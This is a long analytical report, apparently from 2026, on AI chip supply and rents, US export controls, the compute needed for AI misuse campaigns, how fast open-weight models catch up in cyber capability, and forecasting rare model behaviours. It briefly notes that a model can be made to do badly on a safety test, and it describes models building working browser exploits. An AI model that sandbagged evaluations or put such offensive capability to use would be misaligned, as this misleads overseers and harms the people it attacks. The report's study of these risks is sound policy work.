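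The growth rates are stronger evidence. Google's token count and the research firm Exponential View's estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year (10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9). With Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, demand would still more than double relative to supply.

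Epoch AI based its range for the level of demand on heavy users. Some of Apple's software engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI calculated what demand would be if every software engineer who used AI daily used it this intensively. This scenario is a guess about future habits, and the token counts mix large models with small ones that need far fewer operations per token. Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It expected the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models.

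Six months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" of chips, after years in which companies had built on the assumption of insatiable demand. Based on conversations with brokers, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that some AI startups seem to have committed to more servers than they can use. The table gives figures from SemiAnalysis and Ornn, as reported by 凤凰网 and Parekh. SemiAnalysis, whose benchmark Epoch AI used to calibrate its token estimates, also sells research on chip prices, and Ornn publishes an index of actual rental deals.

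| Price of renting Nvidia chips, autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 contracts, November | down 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types |
| B300 in Ornn's index, since mid-October | down 24% |
| H200 in Ornn's index, from its recent peak | down 16% |
| B200 in Ornn's index, since early November | down about 9% |
| SpaceX's small clusters of Blackwell chips | from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12 |
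| SpaceX's 50,000 H200s from early 2027 | offered at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market |

The H200s in the last row became available because Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them.

These prices don't show how busy the chips are. A chip on a five-year contract may sit idle without affecting the rental market, and a chip whose rent has fallen may run all day. Unsold servers are more direct evidence of idle capacity, but only until they sell. The startups' surplus shows that some companies misjudged their own needs, which could happen even if total demand were growing.

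New supply explains much of the fall in rents. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to three sources of supply arriving together, 凤凰网 reports. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases. About 300 megawatts more, previously leased to customers abroad, has to be leased to new customers because of American export rules. For comparison, the world's stock of AI chips required a little over 10 gigawatts when it passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s at a time for February 2027, so today's rents already reflect chips that aren't yet running.

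Musk replied to the SemiAnalysis figures that an average price combines two separate markets. In SpaceX's experience, rents for large clusters with fast links are still rising sharply, and prices have fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips whose users don't need such links. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in high rents, and he gave no prices. But the difference he describes is consistent with training's need for large clusters with fast links, and SpaceX's own price cut applied to small clusters. The cut brought small-cluster prices down to about what Anthropic and Google already pay for large ones, so small customers have mainly stopped paying extra for scarcity.

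The returned H200s are also weak evidence that Anthropic needs less compute. Their capacity is about 4% of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and they are an older design that runs agents poorly. At the rates in Nvidia's benchmark results, all 50,000 H200s together could run 70,000 DeepSeek agents at once, the same number as about 1,200 GB300s.

| | 50,000 H200s at $5 an hour | Newer chips at $11 an hour |
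|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour for 70,000 agents | $250,000 | about $13,400 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent-hour, by rated speed | $5.00 | about $4.40 |

The old chips cost nearly 19 times as much as the new ones for agent work, but the difference is small for work limited by calculation. Anthropic's reasons are not public, and its models differ from DeepSeek's. Still, a company with a fast-growing agent business could sensibly hand back old chips and rent new ones.

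The autumn's prices support only part of Epoch AI's May forecast. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August, even counting the recent decline, as they would in a shortage. Over the same period Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, although Epoch AI had expected tokens from large models to become more expensive. If Anthropic paid such rents and kept its profit margin constant, each chip-hour would have to produce 2.9 times as many tokens (1.48 ÷ 0.51). Better software and newer chips can deliver gains of that size, though Anthropic may also have accepted lower margins. Because rents and token prices moved in opposite directions, a forecaster can't infer from rents alone how many tokens the world's chips produce.

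JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Whether this leads to a lasting surplus depends on demand for tokens, which nobody measures well. For now, the evidence suggests a surplus of old chips and small clusters, but continuing demand for large, well-connected clusters.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

Renting out chips also raises the question of who uses them and for what. In export law, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Governments restrict such items according to what they are, where they are going and who will receive them. A powerful AI chip needs an export licence for some destinations even if the buyer only plans to use it for a civilian purpose such as spam filtering.

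Writers on AI safety often use "dual-use" more broadly, for any hardware, model or skill that can serve harmless or harmful ends. An AI agent that finds a flaw in a web browser does much the same work whether its user plans to repair the flaw or exploit it. A home computer is also dual-use in this sense, because someone can use it to write fraudulent emails, but export rules on AI chips don't apply to it.

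The two meanings call for different kinds of control. A government can test a chip's specifications before export, but it can't test a customer's intentions in the same way, and the chip's rated speed is the same for every customer.

### How American rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per number. It also uses a second score:

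performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest that any of them gives. The 72 GB200 chips in a rack perform 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 10,000 trillion each. Multiplying 10,000 by 4 bits gives each chip a TPP of 40,000. A GB300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 60,000, about four times that of an H100.

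The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test prevents designers from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful chip into many small ones. Suppose a company replaced a chip that has a TPP of 40,000 with ten chips that each have a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 160 square millimetres. Each small chip would fall below 4,800, but its performance density would be 4,000 ÷ 160 = 25, so it would still need a licence.

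Some chips that need an export licence may still be approved for sale to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for shipments to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 meets both limits, while a GB200 far exceeds the TPP limit. The rule also caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. Buyers have to screen their own customers so that prohibited users can't access the chips remotely.

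Licence requirements depend on where a company is based as well as where the chips are going. In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, need a licence for these chips wherever they plan to use them.

### The new rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent computing power from chips it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a data centre in Malaysia without either side needing a licence for the service.

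The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau a significant volume of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total.

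| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Three hundred GB200s fill a little more than four racks. Data centres count together if they are linked and share work as a single system. A data centre that switches chips it already has from other customers to Chinese ones needs a licence if this takes it over the limit, even if it was not the original buyer. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

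The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shopping sites and social networks show their users, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. To apply the exception, data centre operators have to know what their customers run, so the rule comes closer to the broader meaning of dual use. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that included controls on models' parameters and that the government never enforced.

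A Chinese company now has difficulty training a large model while staying below the threshold. Four racks of GB200s have a combined TPP of 11.5 million. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they perform 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take 1.1 years, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 11 years. Renting four racks in each of ten unconnected data centres would help little, because the chips need fast links to train together.

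Serving is different because each rack can work alone. The bureau says it wants to prevent harmful uses of AI, including cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". At the average rate of Epoch AI's fleet with 25,000-token prompts, four racks produce about half a million output tokens per second, so they could generate a billion tokens in 33 minutes without reaching the threshold.

### How much compute misuse needs

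In *Small models, big threats*, a January RAND study, Puri (2026) estimates the hardware needed to run several kinds of harmful campaign with small open-weight models, which he defines as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the campaigns on historical cases so that their sizes would be realistic.

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated size |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | A 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500–25,000 messages of 100–500 tokens in 15–30 days |
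| Political posts from automated accounts | The network of accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens in 15–30 days |
| Fraudulent calls in a cloned voice | Voice scams reported in 2023 | Each reply transcribed, written and spoken within 1–2 seconds |
| Fake nude images for extortion | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |

Puri divided each campaign into steps, such as writing an email or producing a second of speech. He ran small models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how many operations and how much memory traffic each step took. He then randomly sampled the uncertain quantities, such as message length and model size, many times to get a range of requirements for each campaign. He multiplied the upper end of each range by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims, and divided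 the lower end by ten because attackers might use more efficient software.

Most of each range fell within the speed and memory bandwidth of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimates for every campaign, and Puri puts their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars. US export rules covered neither chip at the time.

The largest email campaign needs so little hardware because it consists of only 25,000 × 500 = 12.5 million tokens, or fewer than ten per second over 15 days. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the campaign takes 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, not counting the prompts. An H100 at its full rating would do this in 13 minutes. At a tenth of its rating, it would take about two hours and cost roughly $10 at the rent SpaceX now asks for an H200. Training the 70-billion-parameter example model takes about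 a million times as many operations.

Puri's comparison leaves out memory requirements. At 16 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes, and a V100 has at most 32. An attacker would have to spread the model over several chips or compress it to about 4 bits per parameter, which reduces it to 15 gigabytes. Such compression is common, so the conclusion still holds, but "one V100" is optimistic for the largest models in the study.

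Puri acknowledges that it is less certain whether models of this size are good enough. He cites experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model persuaded people on political questions more effectively than a human control group, and in which people recognized artificial faces and voices only about 60% of the time. But these experiments covered only parts of a campaign, and nobody in the study ran a complete one. Some of the most relevant evidence on email fraud comes from Claude 3.5, a larger model that Anthropic ran on its own servers. Puri answers that small models are catching up. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, though he warns that developers may have tuned some to the tests.

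These quantities are tiny compared with the world's supply of compute. A campaign of a billion tokens would be 80 times larger than the largest text campaign in the study. A fleet producing 6 billion tokens per second would write it in about a sixth of a second, using about one part in 190 million of the fleet's annual output. Ten thousand such campaigns in a year would take less than half an hour of the fleet's time, and no estimate of how developers divide their compute is precise enough to detect that.

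### Limiting misuse through hardware

Since a few old chips are enough, a shortage of compute would not stop campaigns like these, and higher rents would hardly affect their cost. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover them would also restrict a great deal of ordinary work. Puri compared the campaigns with five legitimate jobs, including predicting the structures of 559 proteins and training a recommender system. Two of the jobs need less compute than the Brexit campaign, although Puri reports that every job needs more than any of the campaigns. At two operations per parameter per token, the smallest version of the Brexit campaign takes about 10¹⁶ operations. Puri's table gives at most 10¹⁵ for a day of filtering a company's email and 10¹⁴ for a day of transcribing calls at a call centre. The overlap still supports his main point, because no threshold would allow all the legitimate jobs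 and block the campaigns.

Puri considers the objection that limits on compute at least prevent large-scale attacks. He accepts this for uses such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where more compute enables more harm. For other uses, he argues that small campaigns can have large effects, and notes that the Brexit network posted only about 65,000 messages. Many people believe the network influenced the referendum, but the number of posts doesn't establish that it did, so the example is weaker than he suggests. The Ubiquiti fraud is better evidence because the company reported its loss.

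The reply is strongest for training. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, along with a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Governments can see such runs, and controls on chips can delay them. This also affects misuse, because someone has to train a capable model before anyone can misuse it. Once its developer has released the parameters, however, the controls have little effect on who runs it. (How soon attackers obtain a given capability is a separate question.)

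Hardware is a less reliable sign for large campaigns. Suppose a government wanted a model like Kimi K2.6 to read 20,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people, or 23 million tokens per second. A GB200 rack can process about 3.6 million tokens per second, nearly all of them input, so the job would take seven racks with a combined TPP of 20 million. That is slightly above the threshold in the November rule, and a smaller model would need few enough racks to fall below it.

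Large campaigns are easier to notice in other ways. The Brexit network used 13,000 accounts on one social platform, whose owner could see all of them. Attackers who need the most capable models usually have to send their requests to the companies that run those models. Long hacking attempts with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $800 or more each, so repeated attempts would soon become expensive, and the provider could examine every request. OpenAI has closed accounts that it caught using its models for cyberattacks. Puri expects such measures to push attackers towards small models on their own machines, where no provider can watch them.

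He therefore recommends testing models for dangerous abilities, marking AI-generated content, building AI tools for defenders and teaching the public to recognize fraud. He admits that each has gaps. For example, a developer can make a model do badly on a safety test, and a filter may be unable to tell a phone scam script from ordinary telemarketing.

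## How a capability spreads to more users and attackers

A capable model can run on few chips, but training it costs far more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how the training cost falls over time and who can afford it at each point.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

In their model, a developer's money buys operations, and the operations produce an AI model with a certain performance, such as a certain loss:

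operations = h(investment)

performance = a(operations) = a(h(investment))

The function h depends on the price of chips, and a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so a given performance takes a smaller investment (the access effect) and a given investment produces higher performance (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite two examples of falling training costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price. These costs fell about 3.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year, so threefold a year is a reasonable round figure. The table applies that rate to a capability that costs $100 million to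 train when it first appears.

| Years after the first model with the capability | Cost of training another | Effective compute from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1× |
| 1 | $33 million | 3× |
| 2 | $11 million | 9× |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81× |
| 6 | $140,000 | 729× |

After two years, a developer with $11 million can reproduce the capability. By then the first developer, still spending $100 million, trains with nine times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

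### Three developers

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI tools into their products, spend a lot but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first, no group can afford a model that performs at that level. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it, then the secondary actors, and finally the compute-limited actors, by which time the other two groups are well beyond it.

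Pilz and colleagues give no dates, but budgets make the timing explicit:

wait in years = log(first developer's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If the first developer spends $100 million and efficiency triples every year, a follower with $10 million can reach the same capability after 2.1 years, and one with $100,000 after 6.3 years. The followers still have a tenth and a thousandth of the first developer's effective compute, because efficiency gains increase what everyone's money buys at the same rate.

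A lead in compute matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is hardly more useful, and latecomers catch up. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading, even a slight lead can bring large rewards.

### Where the assumptions fail

The illustration assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and chips, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss how each assumption fails.

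Leading developers have increased their spending rapidly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors double their spending on training compute every two years. If the follower's budget stays at $10 million, its wait then grows each year by log(√2) ÷ log(3), or nearly four months. The follower would take about 3.4 years, instead of 2.1, to match a capability that the leader reaches four years from now.

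Access to better methods is also unequal. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4. Unpublished methods reach other companies through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Some leading developers also design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

Even a published method may help small developers less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest improvements in algorithms save the most compute in the largest training runs. If so, the cost of reaching a capability falls more slowly once small developers can afford it, and assuming a steady threefold gain is too optimistic for them. Gains can also come in jumps, and then how long a follower waits depends on how soon it learns of each one.

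These corrections all lengthen the leader's advantage. The remaining assumption, that people use only models they train themselves, is the least realistic, and without it others get the capability much sooner.

### Renting, restricting and downloading

Most people who use a leading model rent access to it, either through an app or by having their own programs send it requests. They can use a new capability from the day of general release, and they pay for the tokens they use. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses its control over users, because people can remove the safeguards and keep their copies indefinitely.

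| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Organizations chosen by Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3, without its weights | Security partners chosen by its developer, Z.ai |
| End of August | GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Anyone with suitable hardware |

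*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. Fable 5 followed nine weeks later. The Chinese company Z.ai staged its release similarly but much faster, delaying the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Access therefore grew in steps, on dates that companies chose, rather than gradually as training became cheaper. A theft of weights, which Pilz and colleagues also consider, could add another step without warning.

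Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 made capabilities like those of Mythos Preview available to anyone who wanted them. Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's measurements support a slightly weaker claim. On the cybersecurity version of its capability index, *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162) and below Mythos Preview (165).

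### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI concluded in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 ranked between two models that OpenAI had released in March and April, and Epoch AI counted the months from those releases to October. But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag at release was only about five months.

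After every release, the lag grows as time passes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index from Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind the first public closed model with the same score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. An average lag over time will therefore be longer than the lag at release, so the two kinds of estimate can't be compared directly.

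The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag between open-weight and frontier models at release in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It used 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and several longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The ability to carry out long attacks may therefore spread later than the ability to do short tasks, although AISI considers the evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer of those tests.

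The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. This suggests a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general capabilities, but Epoch AI found the opposite. The evidence doesn't show whether hacking skills spread faster or slower than other skills.

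The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports work by Lyptus Research, which measured capability by how long a task takes a human. The length of task that leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months. So at any given time, the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

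| Estimate | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General | 2 months |
| AISI, models released January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
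| *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But the essay also notes that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger in private tests. AISI also thinks its own method slightly underestimates open models. The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so he would not count a score that Mythos Preview reached in April until a public model matched it.

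Later results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same while the capabilities involved have grown. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

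### Why the wait is months and not years

The formula predicts a much longer wait. *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $65 billion and Z.ai's at $1.8 billion, a 36-fold difference. If their training budgets differed as much, Z.ai would need 3.3 years to catch up at a threefold yearly gain, or 1.4 years if training costs fell as fast as the price of a fixed benchmark score, about 13-fold a year. At a threefold yearly gain, a five-month lag corresponds to a budget difference of only 1.6-fold.

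Revenue is only a rough guide to training budgets, because companies also spend investors' money and use much of their compute to serve customers. That probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. A follower can concentrate on one skill, and Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A follower can also skip approaches that the leader has shown to be unnecessary. If it can rent a leading model, it may be able to train its own model on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. It is unclear how much each of these contributed to GLM-5.3.

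Individuals gain even more from models that others have trained. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The formula gives a lag of 6.3 years for someone with $100,000 who has to train the model alone.

The model by Pilz and colleagues is still a good account of who develops a capability first, but it doesn't predict well when other people will get it, since they mostly rent or download it.

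### What an exploit costs with an open model

Once developers publish a model's weights, an attacker pays only to run it. Ament, Edelman and Barry measured this cost with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). They worked offline and allowed the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of compute for each. Some of the exploits used a previously unknown flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and Mozilla fixed.

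The $1,000 covers only the final runs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or over $16,000 per version, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without producing a working exploit. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of repeating a method that already works on one product, not a general price for a browser exploit. Ament and colleagues think a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed against Chrome. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders.

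Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview, a closed model, could build exploits from recent Firefox fixes, about four months before Epoch AI's similar result with GLM-5.3. The two tests differed, so this interval is only a rough check on the measured lag.

Open models can also be cheaper for the same work. AISI paired closed models with open ones and compared their costs on security tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The same money therefore buys 2.5 times as many attempts with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.6, and 45 times as many with DeepSeek as with Opus 4.5. However, both open models came out months later than the closed ones.

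A working exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that an attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. A month is a short test, and people can prepare an attack long before anyone notices it. After a wave of serious flaw disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept to his view but doubted that "fine" was the right word, because he now expects companies to face an expensive change in how they maintain software.

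### How much time defenders get

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs onto users' machines.

Installing a fix can take longer than any earlier step, and a published fix may help an attacker find the flaw in machines that don't have it yet. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Bogaart and colleagues note that the same delay affects phones and routers. Finding flaws early helps only to the extent that companies can fix them and users install the fixes.

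Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep an advantage after a capability spreads, because by then they will have better models that they can use for defence. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. But this advantage has limits, because defensive tools may need legal permission to enter sensitive networks or inspect private messages, and attack may be easier than defence in some fields. For example, even an excellent biological model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

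### Weights without chips

Leaders usually also have far more chips, so they can run many more copies even of a model that everyone can download. By the earlier memory calculation for Kimi K2.6, a server with eight H100s can hold about 31 long agent sessions at once. A company with a thousand GB300 racks can hold about 4.5 million, so it can make about 145,000 times as many attempts at once with the same model.

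Chips and the developers of open models are also concentrated in different countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where the open-model developers Z.ai and Moonshot are based. A large supply of chips matters most for work such as checking millions of programs for flaws. It gives less protection against an attacker who needs only one success, since many kinds of misuse take very little compute.

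### How many people use AI, and how much

OpenAI reported in August that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). The count includes both occasional users and people who rely on it all day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use it more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it. Total use can therefore grow even without new users.

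In polls by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos, the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The share grew 2.4-fold in five months, a pace that can't last long because it would grow only another 5.3-fold even if every adult became a near-daily user. After that, growth in use would have to come from each person using AI more.

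Differences among near-daily users are much larger. The Meta figures above work out to about 700 million tokens per employee in one month. If a billion people each used 60,000 tokens that month, about 2,000 a day, they would match Meta's total, and one Meta employee would use as many tokens as nearly 12,000 of them. The difference in computation is smaller because agents resend their history with every request. Heavy use can also grow fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

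Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer draws on data about 8.3 million messages. In a count of messages rather than people, one person who sends a hundred messages a day has as much weight as a hundred people who each send one. A forecast of how many flaws people will find with AI depends far more on the number of heavy users who look for flaws than on the billion people who have an account.

Even the number of attackers using a capability is unknown. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who said in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2. The discussions show interest in the model, but not how many people went on to use it.

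## How the number of users changes measured output

When more people use a model, the number of published results usually rises, even if the model stays the same. More users make more attempts, and the attempts are more varied because each new user brings different instructions and targets. People also announce successes far more readily than failures, so the public record includes most of the extra successes but few of the extra failures.

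### Dividing a rise between volume and success

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts with AI in one year and 100,000 in the next, while the share that succeeds rises from 1% to 1.5%. Successes then rise from 100 to 1,500, or 15-fold.

| | 1% succeed | 1.5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts | 100 | 150 |
| 100,000 attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Volume contributes a factor of 10 and the success rate a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, volume accounts for log 10 ÷ log 15, or about 85%, of the total.

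The split is less clear when we count successes directly. Of the 1,400 extra successes, 900 would have come from the extra attempts at the old success rate, and 50 from the higher rate on the old number of attempts. The remaining 450 needed both changes, so the higher rate can be credited with either 50 successes or 500, depending on whether those 450 are included.

Even the factor of 1.5 may not come from a change in the model. If the original users still succeed 1% of the time, the newcomers' 90,000 attempts must succeed about 1.56% of the time to bring the total to 1,500. This could happen with the same model if, for example, the original users were searching heavily tested programs for flaws and the newcomers chose programs nobody had searched before.

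### What variety adds

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a model to do a difficult task half the time, and the other 9,999 never work. Two groups each make 100,000 attempts. In the first, 100 people each write one prompt and try it 1,000 times. In the second, 100,000 people each write their own prompt and try it once.

The expected number of successes is five for both groups. But the first group has only a 1% chance of any success, because its 100 prompts probably don't include a good one. If they do, that prompt will succeed about 500 times. The second group has a 99% chance of at least one success. Experiments in which one operator repeats the same prompt are therefore a poor guide to what a large crowd will find.

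A behaviour that never appears in a small test can appear as soon as a model is widely used. Developers typically test for a harmful behaviour with hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users of a popular model send billions of requests a day. If the behaviour occurs in one request out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion requests will produce it about 10,000 times.

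A behaviour can also appear many times after release without ever appearing in testing. If it is absent from 1,000 test requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million requests would produce about 3,000 cases. Someone who saw those cases after the release might mistakenly think that the model had changed.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

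In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict whether a model will show an unwanted behaviour in wide use, even if the behaviour never appeared in testing. An ordinary test records only whether each prompt produced the behaviour. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that prompt. Two prompts that both fail to produce the behaviour in a single run may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and that difference helps predict whether the behaviour will appear once many people use the model.

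The most effective prompts usually carry most of the risk, so the method looks only at them. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly the probability for the best of n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

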